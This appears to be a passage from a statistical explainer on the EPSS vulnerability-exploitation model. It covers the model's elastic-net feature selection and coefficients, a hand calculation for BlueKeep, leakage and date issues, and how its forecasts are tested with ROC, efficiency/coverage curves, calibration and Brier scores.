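Fifty-three features were still too many for a simple formula, and several overlapped. The list included "bypass", "security bypass" and "authentication bypass", for example. Jacobs and colleagues reduced it with the elastic net, a method that subtracts a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood. In the notation of Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, it chooses the coefficients that maximise

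(1/N) ℓ − λ Σ [ ½(1 − α)βⱼ² + α|βⱼ| ]

where N is the number of cases and the sum runs over all the features. The intercept carries no penalty. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture of its two parts.

The method is ridge regression when α is 0, which leaves only the squared part of the penalty, and the lasso when α is 1, which leaves only the absolute values. Under ridge regression, a coefficient of 0.01 adds only 0.00005 times λ to the penalty, so a feature with slight predictive value keeps a small coefficient. Under the lasso, the same coefficient adds 0.01 times λ, or 200 times as much. A feature that improves the fit by less than this gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out of the model.

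The squared part helps when features overlap. Given several copies of the same feature, ridge regression divides the coefficient equally among them, while the lasso tends to keep one of a closely related group and drop the rest. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the penalties so that related features tend to enter or leave the model together. They also found that the combination shrinks coefficients twice, which adds bias without making the estimates much more stable, and they corrected this by scaling the coefficients back up. Jacobs and colleagues write that they used Zou and Hastie's method because of how it handles related features. They do not report their value of α.

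Trying every combination of 53 features would mean fitting about nine quadrillion models. The elastic net offers a much shorter list. The usual procedure starts with λ so high that every coefficient is zero and lowers it in steps. Features enter as the penalty weakens, and each step gives one candidate model. Jacobs and colleagues judged the candidates by two measures. One was PR AUC, which summarises the trade-off between efficiency and coverage. The other was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for its size:

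BIC = k ln N − 2ℓ

Here k is the number of coefficients, and a lower BIC is better. With 25,159 vulnerabilities, ln N is 10.1. An extra feature therefore lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 5.07, which means making the observed outcomes more than about 160 times as probable under the model.

The BIC was lowest with sixteen features. Adding more features raised it and improved the PR AUC only slightly. The 37 features dropped were 29 tags, including "privilege escalation" and "buffer overflow", and eight vendors, including Cisco, Oracle and Red Hat. In the final formula, the vendor contribution for a Cisco vulnerability is therefore zero, the same as for one from a little-known company.

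Jacobs and colleagues say they selected these features using all the available data. Their tests on later vulnerabilities draw on the same two-year sample, so the tests are a stricter check of the coefficients than of the choice of features.

### The sixteen coefficients

The table combines the published coefficients and standard errors with the raw exploitation rates. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. The last column is e raised to the power of the coefficient, which is the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of exploitation.

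| Feature | Vulnerabilities | Share exploited | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor: Microsoft | 1,333 | 21.2% | 2.44 | 0.111 | 11.5 |
| Vendor: IBM | 1,202 | 7.2% | 2.07 | 0.138 | 7.9 |
| Weaponised code | 283 | 37.1% | 2.00 | 0.164 | 7.4 |
| Vendor: Adobe | 747 | 15.9% | 1.91 | 0.136 | 6.8 |
| Vendor: HP | 308 | 11.0% | 1.62 | 0.213 | 5.1 |
| Proof-of-concept code | 2,212 | 16.5% | 1.50 | 0.091 | 4.5 |
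| Vendor: Apache | 354 | 9.3% | 1.10 | 0.231 | 3.0 |
| Reference count, as ln(count + 1) | 25,159 | – | 1.01 | 0.078 | 2.7 per unit |
| Tag: code execution | 7,278 | 7.1% | 0.57 | 0.096 | 1.8 |
| Tag: remote | 10,681 | 5.4% | 0.23 | 0.089 | 1.3 |
| Tag: denial of service | 8,547 | 5.6% | 0.22 | 0.098 | 1.2 |
| Tag: web | 5,317 | 4.9% | 0.06 | 0.091 | 1.1 |
| Tag: memory corruption | 1,570 | 11.7% | −0.20 | 0.126 | 0.82 |
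| Tag: local | 2,686 | 3.5% | −0.63 | 0.143 | 0.53 |
| Vendor: Google | 1,852 | 0.8% | −0.89 | 0.280 | 0.41 |
| Vendor: Apple | 877 | 0.8% | −1.92 | 0.399 | 0.15 |
| Intercept | – | – | −6.18 | 0.143 | – |

The intercept corresponds to a 0.2% probability of exploitation for a vulnerability that has no references, no exploit code and none of the listed tags, and whose vendor is not one of the seven.

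A coefficient compares vulnerabilities that are alike in the other fifteen features. The odds of exploitation are 7.4 times as high for a vulnerability with weaponised code as for a similar one without it. The odds for a vulnerability in an Apple product are 0.15 times those for a similar one in an unlisted vendor's product. If a vulnerability has both weaponised and proof-of-concept code, the coefficients add up to 3.50, and the odds are 33 times as high as for a similar one with neither. These multipliers for exploit code are the same for every product because the formula has no terms for combinations of features.

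The reference count works differently because it is a number. Taking the logarithm makes each additional reference matter less than the one before. Going from one reference to three doubles count + 1, which roughly doubles the odds of exploitation when the coefficient is close to 1. Doubling the odds again takes four more references.

A coefficient's standard error depends mostly on how many vulnerabilities with that feature were exploited. Apple's coefficient has the largest standard error, 0.399, because only about seven of the 877 Apple vulnerabilities were exploited. A few more exploited Apple vulnerabilities would have changed the coefficient noticeably.

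Jacobs and colleagues report standard errors and significance tests, so they seem to have refitted the sixteen features as an ordinary logistic regression, without the penalty, though the paper does not say so explicitly. If so, a rough check suggests that fewer features would have given a lower BIC. Squaring the ratio of a coefficient to its standard error gives approximately the drop in 2ℓ from removing that feature. The result is 0.4 for "web", 2.5 for "memory corruption", 5.0 for "denial of service" and 6.7 for "remote". All four are below 10.1, the BIC penalty per feature, so removing any one of them would probably have lowered the BIC, although keeping them adds only a few cells to a spreadsheet. The elastic net search could not test these removals because it compared only the sets of features that appeared as λ fell.

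### Why raw rates and coefficients differ

Attackers exploited 11.7% of the vulnerabilities tagged "memory corruption", three times the overall rate. The published counts imply a coefficient of about +1.4 in a regression with that feature alone, but its coefficient in the full model is −0.20.

The reversal is possible because features occur together. In this invented example, one vendor attracts many attacks and also has a large share of the memory corruption flaws:

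| | With memory corruption | Without memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily attacked vendor | 90 of 500 exploited (18%) | 100 of 500 exploited (20%) |
| All other vendors | 9 of 500 exploited (1.8%) | 190 of 9,500 exploited (2%) |
| Total | 99 of 1,000 exploited (9.9%) | 290 of 10,000 exploited (2.9%) |

Memory corruption appears to more than triple the risk in the totals, but it slightly lowers the risk within each row. The total is high because half of the memory corruption flaws belong to the heavily attacked vendor, compared with one in twenty of the other flaws. The memory corruption tag therefore adds little to a model that already includes the vendor.

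Something similar presumably happened in the real data, where Microsoft, Adobe and exploit code each have their own large coefficient. The coefficient of −0.20 is weak evidence that memory corruption lowers the odds. Its conventional 95% interval runs from −0.45 to +0.05, so the data are also consistent with no difference.

IBM moves in the opposite direction, with a lower raw rate (7.2%) than Adobe, HP and Apache but a higher coefficient than all three. Google and Apple have the same raw rate, 0.8%, but Google's coefficient is −0.89 and Apple's is −1.92. In an ordinary fit, the average forecast for each vendor must match its observed rate. The other features must therefore give Apple's vulnerabilities higher scores than Google's on the whole, and Apple's more negative coefficient brings them back down.

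Changing the list of features can change the coefficients too. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, give the example of a new gadget. Younger people might be less likely to buy it than older people, but more likely to buy it than older people with the same income. The effect of age then has one sign in a model without income and the opposite sign in a model with it. Neither model is wrong, because the first compares people of different ages overall and the second compares people of different ages with the same income.

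Automatic selection can cause such a reversal without anyone noticing. In *TwinPoSI*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) constructed data with 303 features, one of which had a true coefficient of +1. The lasso kept 45 features, including that one, and left out 61 weak ones that also mattered. In the reduced model, the best value for the same coefficient was about −0.6. They designed the example to show the problem at its worst and used linear rather than logistic regression, but it is still a reason not to read the sixteen coefficients as fixed properties of vendors or types of flaw.

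### Association and cause

Jacobs and colleagues attribute Google's negative coefficient to the company's close involvement in the CVE process, which leads to more of its flaws receiving identifiers, rather than to unusually safe software. Only about 15 of Google's 1,852 vulnerabilities in the sample were exploited, compared with 283 of Microsoft's 1,333.

Suppose Google had filed only half as many CVEs, and the missing ones were all unexploited flaws that otherwise resembled the rest. The same 15 attacks would then be spread over 926 vulnerabilities, and the exploited share would double to 1.6%. The coefficient would rise by about 0.7, from −0.89 to about −0.2, even though Google's products and the attacks on them were the same.

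Filing habits also change over time. Google had more vulnerabilities than Microsoft in the two-year sample, but not in the complete CVE list up to the end of 2022, where Jacobs and colleagues counted 9,100 for Google and 10,127 for Microsoft.

The authors' explanations for the other vendors are plausible but untested. They attribute Microsoft's coefficient to how widespread its products are and how long attackers have targeted them, Adobe's to its Acrobat software, and IBM's to a few widely used products, above all the WebSphere server. They write that Apple is a closed platform that exploit writers have traditionally targeted less. Another possible reason for Apple's coefficient is that the network sensors are badly placed to detect attacks on phones and laptops, and the regression cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

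The features can still be useful in a forecast. A long list of references may mean that many people consider a flaw important, and a defender can use that sign without knowing why they do. But deleting the links from a CVE record would lower the flaw's score without discouraging attackers.

The distinction matters most for exploit code. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the model makes it easy to ask how much the probability of exploitation should rise if somebody releases proof-of-concept code. This is a reasonable question about updating a forecast, since the vulnerability then belongs with others that have code, and its odds rise by a factor of 4.5. But that does not mean publishing the code causes the increase. Researchers may choose to write code for flaws that were already attractive to attackers or already under attack. Code and exploitation would then occur together even if publication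 made no difference. Measuring the effect of publication would require comparing vulnerabilities that were equally attractive beforehand, and the sixteen features do not guarantee that.

### Standard errors after selection

The standard errors in the table are probably too small. The usual formulas assume that the analyst chose the features before looking at the outcomes. Here the choice depended partly on the outcomes, so it favoured features that look strong in this sample, partly by chance. If none of the 35 tags had a real association with exploitation, we would still expect one or two to pass a test at the 5% level.

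Berk and colleagues distinguish formal selection by an algorithm, informal selection from charts and diagnostics, and human judgement after seeing the results. After any of these, ordinary standard errors are no longer guaranteed to be valid, because a different sample might have produced a different model. The 2019 procedure combined an algorithm with expert review, so the uncertainty is hard to calculate because nobody can rerun the experts' judgement on thousands of simulated samples. Berk and colleagues propose widening the intervals enough to cover every model the analyst might have chosen. This works for any method of selection, but they developed it for linear regression, and the intervals are often wider than necessary.

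Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) shows ordinary intervals for seven features selected by the lasso and describes them as too short to cover the true values as often as they should. *In Defense of the Indefensible* (2017) argues that ordinary intervals after the lasso can be approximately right under certain conditions, one of which is that the analyst sets the strength of the penalty without using the data. Jacobs and colleagues set it by comparing the BIC of models fitted to their data, so that argument does not apply to their table.

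This hardly matters for the largest coefficients. The coefficient for Microsoft is 22 times its standard error, and it would remain clearly positive if the true standard error were several times as large. The coefficients for "remote" and "denial of service" are only 2.6 and 2.2 times their standard errors, so their reported statistical significance deserves little trust. An error in these two coefficients would do limited harm to a forecast. If "denial of service" had no association with exploitation, including it would raise a forecast of 2% to 2.5%.

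## Computing the probability for one vulnerability by hand

Jacobs and colleagues demonstrate the formula on CVE-2019-0708, a flaw nicknamed BlueKeep. It is in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets people operate a computer over a network, and it affects Windows 7 and some other older versions. An attacker who sends a specially crafted request can run any program on the machine without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) calls the flaw "wormable" because malware could use it to spread from one computer to the next, the way WannaCry spread around the world in 2017.

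### The published calculation

Six of the sixteen features apply to BlueKeep, and the other ten are zero. The table lists features in the same order as the paper. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, show how the total builds up.

| Input | Value | Added to log odds | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | always 1 | −6.18 | −6.18 | 0.2% |
| Vendor: Microsoft | 1 | 2.44 | −3.74 | 2.3% |
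| Weaponised code | 1 | 2.00 | −1.74 | 14.9% |
| Proof-of-concept code | 1 | 1.50 | −0.24 | 44.0% |
| Reference count | ln(10 + 1) ≈ 2.4 | 1.01 × 2.4 = 2.424 | 2.184 | 89.9% |
| Tag: code execution | 1 | 0.57 | 2.754 | 94.0% |
| Tag: remote | 1 | 0.23 | 2.984 | 95.2% |

The last step converts the log odds into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−2.984)) = 1/(1 + 0.0506) = 0.952

The formula therefore gives BlueKeep a 95.2% chance of exploitation within twelve months of publication. The conference slides by Jacobs and colleagues give 95.1%, presumably because they used coefficients with more decimal places.

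The ten references add almost as much as the Microsoft coefficient. Only 4% of the CVEs in the sample had ten or more.

Assigning the tags takes some judgement. MITRE's *CVE-2019-0708*, the official record, now links to two postings titled "Denial of Service", and in it CISA has classified the flaw as a "use after free", a type of memory error. The paper sets both the "denial of service" and "memory corruption" tags to zero. Setting only the "denial of service" tag to one would raise the forecast to 96.1%, and setting only the "memory corruption" tag to one would lower it to 94.2%, so the choice makes little difference here.

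### Changing one input at a time

Only the first row of the next table comes from the paper. The others apply its formula to altered inputs.

| Case | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| BlueKeep as published | 2.984 | 95.2% |
| Weaponised code only | 1.484 | 82% |
| Proof-of-concept code only | 0.984 | 73% |
| No exploit code | −0.516 | 37% |
| One reference instead of ten | 1.260 | 78% |
| A vendor without its own coefficient | 0.544 | 63% |

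Removing weaponised code from the full BlueKeep case lowers the forecast by 22 percentage points, from 95% to 73%. When there is no proof-of-concept code, removing weaponised code lowers the forecast by 44 points, from 82% to 37% (the difference was calculated before rounding). The log odds fall by 2.00 in both cases. An analyst explaining a changed score can therefore attribute a fixed amount of log odds to each feature, but not a fixed number of percentage points.

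A hypothetical remote code-execution flaw in a Google product, with three references and no exploit code, comes out very differently:

−6.18 − 0.89 + 1.01 × ln(3 + 1) + 0.57 + 0.23 = −4.87

Log odds of −4.87 correspond to a probability of about 0.8%. If both kinds of exploit code appeared, the log odds would rise by 3.50 to −1.37, and the probability would rise to about 20%. The same increase in log odds raises BlueKeep's probability from 37% to 95%.

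A real flaw published the same week as BlueKeep also scores low. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of May 13, 2019* (2019) lists a flaw in the firmware of a dashboard camera, with one reference and a severity score of 10.0, the same as BlueKeep's. The formula has no coefficient for the camera's maker. Even with all four tags that raise the score, it would give this flaw only about a 1.2% probability of exploitation, as long as no exploit code was available.

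### Correcting the publication date

Jacobs and colleagues write that BlueKeep "was published Nov 26th, 2018", but according to MITRE, that is the day Microsoft reserved the identifier. The record gives the publication date as 16 May 2019, two days after Microsoft disclosed the flaw and released a fix (Microsoft, *Remote Desktop Services Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2019).

Reserving a number only sets it aside for later use. Another vulnerability database, GCVE (2019), lists a second Microsoft flaw with the same reservation date but a publication date of 8 January 2019, so Microsoft probably reserved a batch of numbers at once.

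Correcting the start date from reservation to publication moves the end of the twelve-month forecast window from November 2019 to May 2020. The paper's date would have wrongly excluded a first attack in January 2020.

### What was known on each day

A forecast may use only information available on the day it is made. BlueKeep's inputs changed considerably in the ten weeks after publication. In the first week, CISA listed one reference for it, and Microsoft stated in its original advisory that nobody had previously disclosed the flaw publicly or exploited it.

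On 23 July the security company Immunity announced a working BlueKeep exploit in Canvas, its commercial toolkit for testing a network's defences (Bisson, 2019). Canvas is one of the three toolkits that Jacobs and colleagues searched for weaponised code. A week later, according to Rapid7's *BlueKeep Exploits May Be Coming* (2019), Metasploit still had only a scanner, which checks whether a machine has the flaw. The "1" for weaponised code therefore probably comes from the Canvas exploit.

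| Date | Inputs | Log odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | One reference, no exploit code | −2.24 | 9.6% |
| Just before 23 July | Ten references, proof-of-concept code | 0.98 | 73% |
| After 23 July | The same, with weaponised code | 2.98 | 95.2% |

The first two forecasts come from applying the published formula, and the second assumes that the references and proof-of-concept code were already available. Jacobs and colleagues presented the 95.2% forecast in August, before the first known attack. But a defender who used the formula on the day of publication would have seen 9.6%, which is above the 3.7% base rate but not high enough to cause alarm. Microsoft considered malicious use highly likely when it released the fix, but the formula has no input for expert opinion or for whether a flaw is wormable.

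The formula has no input for elapsed time. By August, BlueKeep had gone more than two months without a known attack, yet the formula still gave the probability for the full twelve months. The Cyentia Institute's figures imply that about 57% of the vulnerabilities exploited within a year have their first recorded attempt in the first month. If that pattern applied to BlueKeep, a forecast of 95% should have fallen to about 89% after a month with no recorded attempt, and a forecast of 20% to about 10%.

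### Exploit code that appears after the attack

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information from after the forecast date, especially information that exists because the event happened. Exploit code is an obvious risk, because researchers and toolkit makers may release it for flaws already under attack. If the training data record only that the code exists, not when it was released, code that followed an attack will look like a warning of it.

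Jacobs and colleagues do not rule out leakage, and its extent, if any, is unknown. They report collecting whether proof-of-concept or weaponised code "exists", but give no dates for the code and no rule excluding code published after the first attack. The same uncertainty applies to the reference count and to the tags, which they took from the linked pages.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar vulnerabilities, 100 have exploit code before any attacks. Attackers later exploit 10 of these 100 and 18 of the other 900. Researchers then write exploit code for 12 of those 18.

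| When the code is counted | Exploited, of those with code | Exploited, of those without code | Coefficient for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 10 of 100 (10%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1.69 |
| At the end of the year | 22 of 112 (20%) | 6 of 888 (0.7%) | 3.58 |

For a defender who uses it before the attacks, a model fitted to the year-end count would give a forecast twice as high as it should be for flaws with code, and about a third of what it should be for flaws without code. The second error is more dangerous for new vulnerabilities, because code has had little time to appear for most of them. If the 2019 data contained many such cases, the 9.6% for BlueKeep on its first day was probably too low.

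Testing on later vulnerabilities does not expose the problem if the test data also count code at the end of the year, because the late code would improve the test results as well.

References can leak the outcome in the same way. BlueKeep's record now has fourteen references from its original publisher, plus a link that CISA added to the flaw's entry in KEV. That link exists only because attackers exploited BlueKeep, so a model trained on today's record would have the outcome among its inputs.

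The remedy is to rebuild each case using only the information available on the forecast day, which requires dated copies of the inputs, or at least the date each item appeared. *Expected Exploitability* evaluates its classifiers at set times, such as 30 days after disclosure, and recommends comparing a vulnerability's latest score with those of others disclosed at about the same time.

*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) forecasts whether exploit code will be published for a flaw. For most flaws with such code, the code was already public when NVD disclosed the flaw. The paper argues that these flaws are not really candidates for prediction, because a database search can identify them, and it runs one experiment without them. EPSS forecasts attacks, so exploit code that is public before an attack is a legitimate input. For EPSS, the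 equivalent cases to remove would be flaws that attackers had already used before the forecast.

### The first attacks and the limits of one case

The first known exploitation of BlueKeep hit honeypots run by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont on 23 October 2019, according to the trade site TechTarget. On 2 November, Beaumont reported that the honeypots had crashed. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) traced the crashes to an attempt at mass exploitation. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) confirmed that the attackers had used a Metasploit module, and found that they installed cryptocurrency-mining software on machines that the attack did not crash.

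Exploitation attempts may have begun earlier. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) announced the module on 6 September, and from that day Microsoft saw crashes of the remote desktop service rise from 10 to 100 a day. Microsoft considered the module a likely cause, but we can't tell from crash counts whether criminals or people testing their own machines were using it.

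The date in the sensors' records could be even earlier. Rapid7 warned that an attack with the module looks much like a BlueKeep scan at the network level, and Bisson reported in July that a cryptocurrency-mining botnet had acquired a BlueKeep scanner. Sensors using a signature that matched both might have recorded a scan as an exploitation attempt months before October. All these dates fall within twelve months of publication, so BlueKeep counts as exploited whichever one is used.

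The exploitation of BlueKeep is weak evidence for the 95% forecast, because that outcome is only about twice as probable if the true chance was 95% as it is if the true chance was 50%. If BlueKeep had not been exploited, that would not have refuted the forecast either, since one in twenty vulnerabilities with a 95% forecast should go unexploited. In the tests by Jacobs and colleagues, the vulnerability with the highest forecast, 92.1%, had no recorded exploitation.

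BlueKeep was also an unusually easy case. It had the highest score of any vulnerability in the year after the training sample, and the US National Security Agency had issued a rare advisory about it.

Checking whether the probabilities are accurate requires many forecasts. The slides by Jacobs and colleagues list the twenty highest scores from that year, which run from 95.1% down to 56.4%. The scores add up to 13.9, so if they were right, attackers should have exploited about fourteen of the twenty vulnerabilities. If the outcomes were independent, any number from ten to eighteen would have been unsurprising. If attackers had exploited all twenty, that would have suggested the scores were too low.

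## Testing the forecasts against later outcomes

Testing a forecasting model means comparing many forecasts with what attackers did afterwards. Exploited vulnerabilities should have higher scores than the rest, and the predicted probabilities should match how often exploitation occurs. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other. Neither result is reliable if outcomes from the test period influenced the model, so the tester first separates the data used to build the model from the data used to test it.

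### Training on the past and testing on the future

Jacobs and colleagues tested the 2019 regression with a rolling forecast origin. They picked a date, fitted the model to vulnerabilities from before it, and scored vulnerabilities from after it. They then moved the date forward and repeated the process. Every forecast concerned vulnerabilities newer than those in the training data, as it would for a defender. The drawback is that the test covers only part of the sample, because the oldest vulnerabilities serve only for training.

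A more common method, cross-validation, usually ignores dates. In the five-fold version, the tester shuffles the cases, divides them into five groups and fits the model five times, each time leaving out a different group to test on. Cross-validation works well when the cases are independent and nothing changes over time, but attackers change their targets.

Suppose a router maker discloses 100 vulnerabilities a year, and attackers exploit 2 from the first year and 30 from the second. A model fitted to the first year gives each new flaw a 2% chance of exploitation, which is too low by a factor of fifteen. If the tester instead shuffles the two years together before splitting them into training and test groups, the model predicts the average rate of 16%, and about 16% of the flaws in each test group turn out to be exploited. The shuffled test therefore makes the model look accurate, even though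 a defender who used it to forecast the second year from the first would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Text features can leak information from the future in the same way. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* gives the example of a term coined later to describe exploited flaws. With a random split, the model can train on the term and then be tested on data from before anyone used it. The paper criticises two earlier studies, one of them by Sabottke and colleagues, for splitting their data at random.

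In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They found that correcting timing errors and unrealistic proportions of malware could lower the performance of well-known malware detectors by up to 50%. Malware comes in families, so one variant in the training data can help a detector recognise many others in the test. Vulnerabilities may be less prone to this, though vendors often disclose related flaws together. Jacobs and colleagues also ran a five-fold test in 2019, but only for comparison, and warned that it could mislead.

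Even when cases are divided by date, the training labels can include information from after the split. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025), a paper on detecting flaws in source code, recommends training only on the labels available at each point in time. For a twelve-month forecast made on 1 January 2018, the full outcome was known only for CVEs published by 1 January 2017, which covers just seven months of the 2019 paper's sample. A model trained on everything published before 2018 would have learned from attacks that had not happened by that date. Jacobs and colleagues state that the training data always came before the test data, but they do not say whether they left a gap between the two so that the training outcomes would be known.

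Version 3 has a shorter forecast window, 30 days, and a clearer test. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022, scored the published CVEs as they stood on 1 December, and compared the scores with exploitation recorded up to 30 December. The gap in November leaves time to observe the 30-day outcomes for the last of the training data. According to FIRST, the developers can reconstruct what they knew on any past date because they record when each piece of information appeared.

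Most of the CVEs in the December test were also in the training data, along with their record of exploitation over the previous year. This matches daily use, since defenders want scores for old flaws as well as new ones, but the test doesn't measure how well the model forecasts exploitation of newly published flaws.

### Measuring the ranking

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct, is a poor measure for rare events. Attackers exploited 276 (4.2%) of the 6,550 vulnerabilities in the 2019 comparison sample, so answering "no" every time would have been 95.8% accurate.

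A better approach is to try many cutoffs and see which vulnerabilities each one selects. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The true positive rate, also called coverage, is the share of exploited vulnerabilities selected, and the false positive rate is the share of unexploited vulnerabilities selected. The efficiency/coverage curve replaces the false positive rate with efficiency, the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploited.

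Jacobs and colleagues published several cutoffs for the 2019 model, which they chose to match the coverage of CVSS thresholds. Their counts give these points on the two curves:

| Cutoff | Selected | Exploited, of those selected | Coverage | False positive rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.1% | 61 | 41 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 67% |
| 19.8% | 181 | 69 | 25.0% | 1.8% | 38% |
| 5.8% | 738 | 135 | 48.9% | 9.6% | 18% |
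| 3.68% | 1,091 | 173 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 16% |
| 1.71% | 1,712 | 218 | 79.0% | 23.8% | 13% |
| 0.54% | 4,443 | 267 | 96.7% | 66.6% | 6% |

The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited vulnerability has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The abstract of *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (2021), the peer-reviewed article on this model, reports 0.838. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives about 0.83, so the published figure agrees well with the 2019 counts.

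The model's results in the efficiency column are much less impressive than its area of 0.838 under the ROC curve. At the 3.68% cutoff, the model catches 63% of the exploited vulnerabilities and wrongly selects only 15% of the others, which puts it well above the ROC plot's diagonal line for random choice. But that 15% amounts to 918 vulnerabilities, compared with the 173 exploited ones it catches, so five out of six repairs go to flaws with no recorded attack. The false positive rate doesn't show this because its denominator is the 6,274 unexploited vulnerabilities.

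The same point on the ROC curve can correspond to very different efficiencies, depending on the base rate:

| Base rate | Coverage | False positive rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.7% | 14.6% | 81% |
| 4.2% | 62.7% | 14.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 62.7% | 14.6% | 4% |

This is also why an artificially balanced test set, with equal numbers of exploited and unexploited vulnerabilities, makes a model look more useful than it is. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* finds this problem in two earlier studies. One, by Edkrantz and Said, reported 83% accuracy on a balanced test set, although only 27% of the vulnerabilities in their full data had exploit code.

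For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues chose the area under the efficiency/coverage curve (PR AUC) as their main measure because ROC curves can mislead when so few cases are positive. However, PR AUC values from data sets with different base rates are not directly comparable, because a random ranking scores roughly the base rate.

One of the 2019 tests shows how the curves differ. Jacobs and colleagues tested the model on vulnerabilities that scanners had found open in corporate networks, which made up only 44% of the CVEs in the two-year sample. The ROC curve barely improved, but the middle of the efficiency/coverage curve rose. They suggest that companies and scanner makers concentrate on popular products, for which the data are better. A higher base rate of exploitation among those vulnerabilities could also explain the result, since it would raise efficiency without moving the ROC curve.

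### Checking the size of the probabilities

Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every forecast would leave the curves unchanged, but a defender who used the numbers as probabilities would expect half as many attacks.

A calibration plot tests whether the forecast probabilities match how often vulnerabilities are exploited. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the share of its vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. If the two match, the points lie close to the diagonal. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* recommends such plots in reply to critics who cite a single attack that EPSS "failed to predict".

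A point on the plot is less certain when its bin holds few vulnerabilities. If attackers exploited 28 of the 120 vulnerabilities in a bin, for example, the observed rate is 23%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 31%. In the 2019 plot, the points followed the diagonal and mostly stayed within such intervals. Jacobs and colleagues called the model "fairly well-calibrated".

Most of the forecasts were very low, with 76% of them at 2% or less:

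| | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Exploited | 2.1% | 5.7% | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Not exploited | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The average forecast was six times as high for the exploited vulnerabilities as for the others. But the two groups overlap considerably. A few high forecasts pull the averages up, and half of the exploited vulnerabilities had forecasts below 5.7%.

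The mean forecast of 3.0% is well below the 4.2% of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the comparison sample. Jacobs and colleagues do not state that the two figures describe the same vulnerabilities, but other figures suggest that they do. In the comparison sample, a cutoff of 19.8% selected exactly a quarter of the exploited vulnerabilities, and 19.8% is also the upper quartile for exploited vulnerabilities in the forecast table. A cutoff of 5.8% selected just under half, which is consistent with their median forecast of 5.7%.

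If they are the same, the forecasts implied about 197 exploited vulnerabilities, and the sensors recorded 276, or 40% more. If outcomes were independent, the total would rarely differ from the forecast by more than about 28 by chance. Attacks on related flaws tend to occur together, which widens that margin, but a gap of 79 is still hard to explain by chance.

A rising base rate probably explains part of the gap. If the 6,550 vulnerabilities belong to the two-year sample, the other 18,609 had an exploitation rate of 3.5%. A model fitted to a period with a lower rate will tend to underestimate exploitation when the rate rises. The gap does not affect the ranking, but an organisation that added up the probabilities to plan its work would have prepared for too few attacks.

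The published cutoffs also show where the forecasts were too low. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the cutoff table gives the number of vulnerabilities in each band. The third column shows that number multiplied by the lowest and highest forecasts in the band.

| Forecast | Vulnerabilities | Exploited, if the forecasts were right | Actually exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.54% | 2,107 | 1 to 11 | 9 |
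| 0.54% to 1.71% | 2,731 | 15 to 47 | 49 |
| 1.71% to 3.68% | 621 | 11 to 23 | 45 |
| 3.68% to 5.8% | 353 | 13 to 20 | 38 |
| 5.8% to 19.8% | 557 | 32 to 110 | 66 |
| 19.8% to 44.1% | 120 | 24 to 53 | 28 |
| 44.1% and above | 61 | 27 to 56 | 41 |

For forecasts between 1.71% and 5.8%, attackers exploited 83 vulnerabilities, but the forecasts allowed for at most 43. The error is easy to miss by eye because that range takes up only 4% of the width of a plot from 0 to 100%. It matters because a defender who wants to catch most of the exploited flaws has to set a cutoff in this range. At higher forecasts, the counts are consistent with the probabilities, though the bands are too wide for a strict test.

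### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if attackers exploited the vulnerability and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives three vulnerabilities these forecasts, and attackers exploit only the first:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.01 |
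| 5% | 0 | 0.0025 |

The Brier score is 0.1725/3, or 0.0575. One of the three vulnerabilities was exploited, so the simplest benchmark for judging this score is to forecast a probability of one third for each, which scores 0.222. The Brier skill score is the share of the benchmark's error that the model removes, here 1 − 0.0575/0.222, or 74%.

Any sensible forecast of a rare event gets a low Brier score. If the base rate is b, giving every vulnerability the probability b scores b(1 − b). Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for version 3 and describe it as very low, but if the base rate were 1.65%, this constant forecast would get the same score without distinguishing between vulnerabilities.

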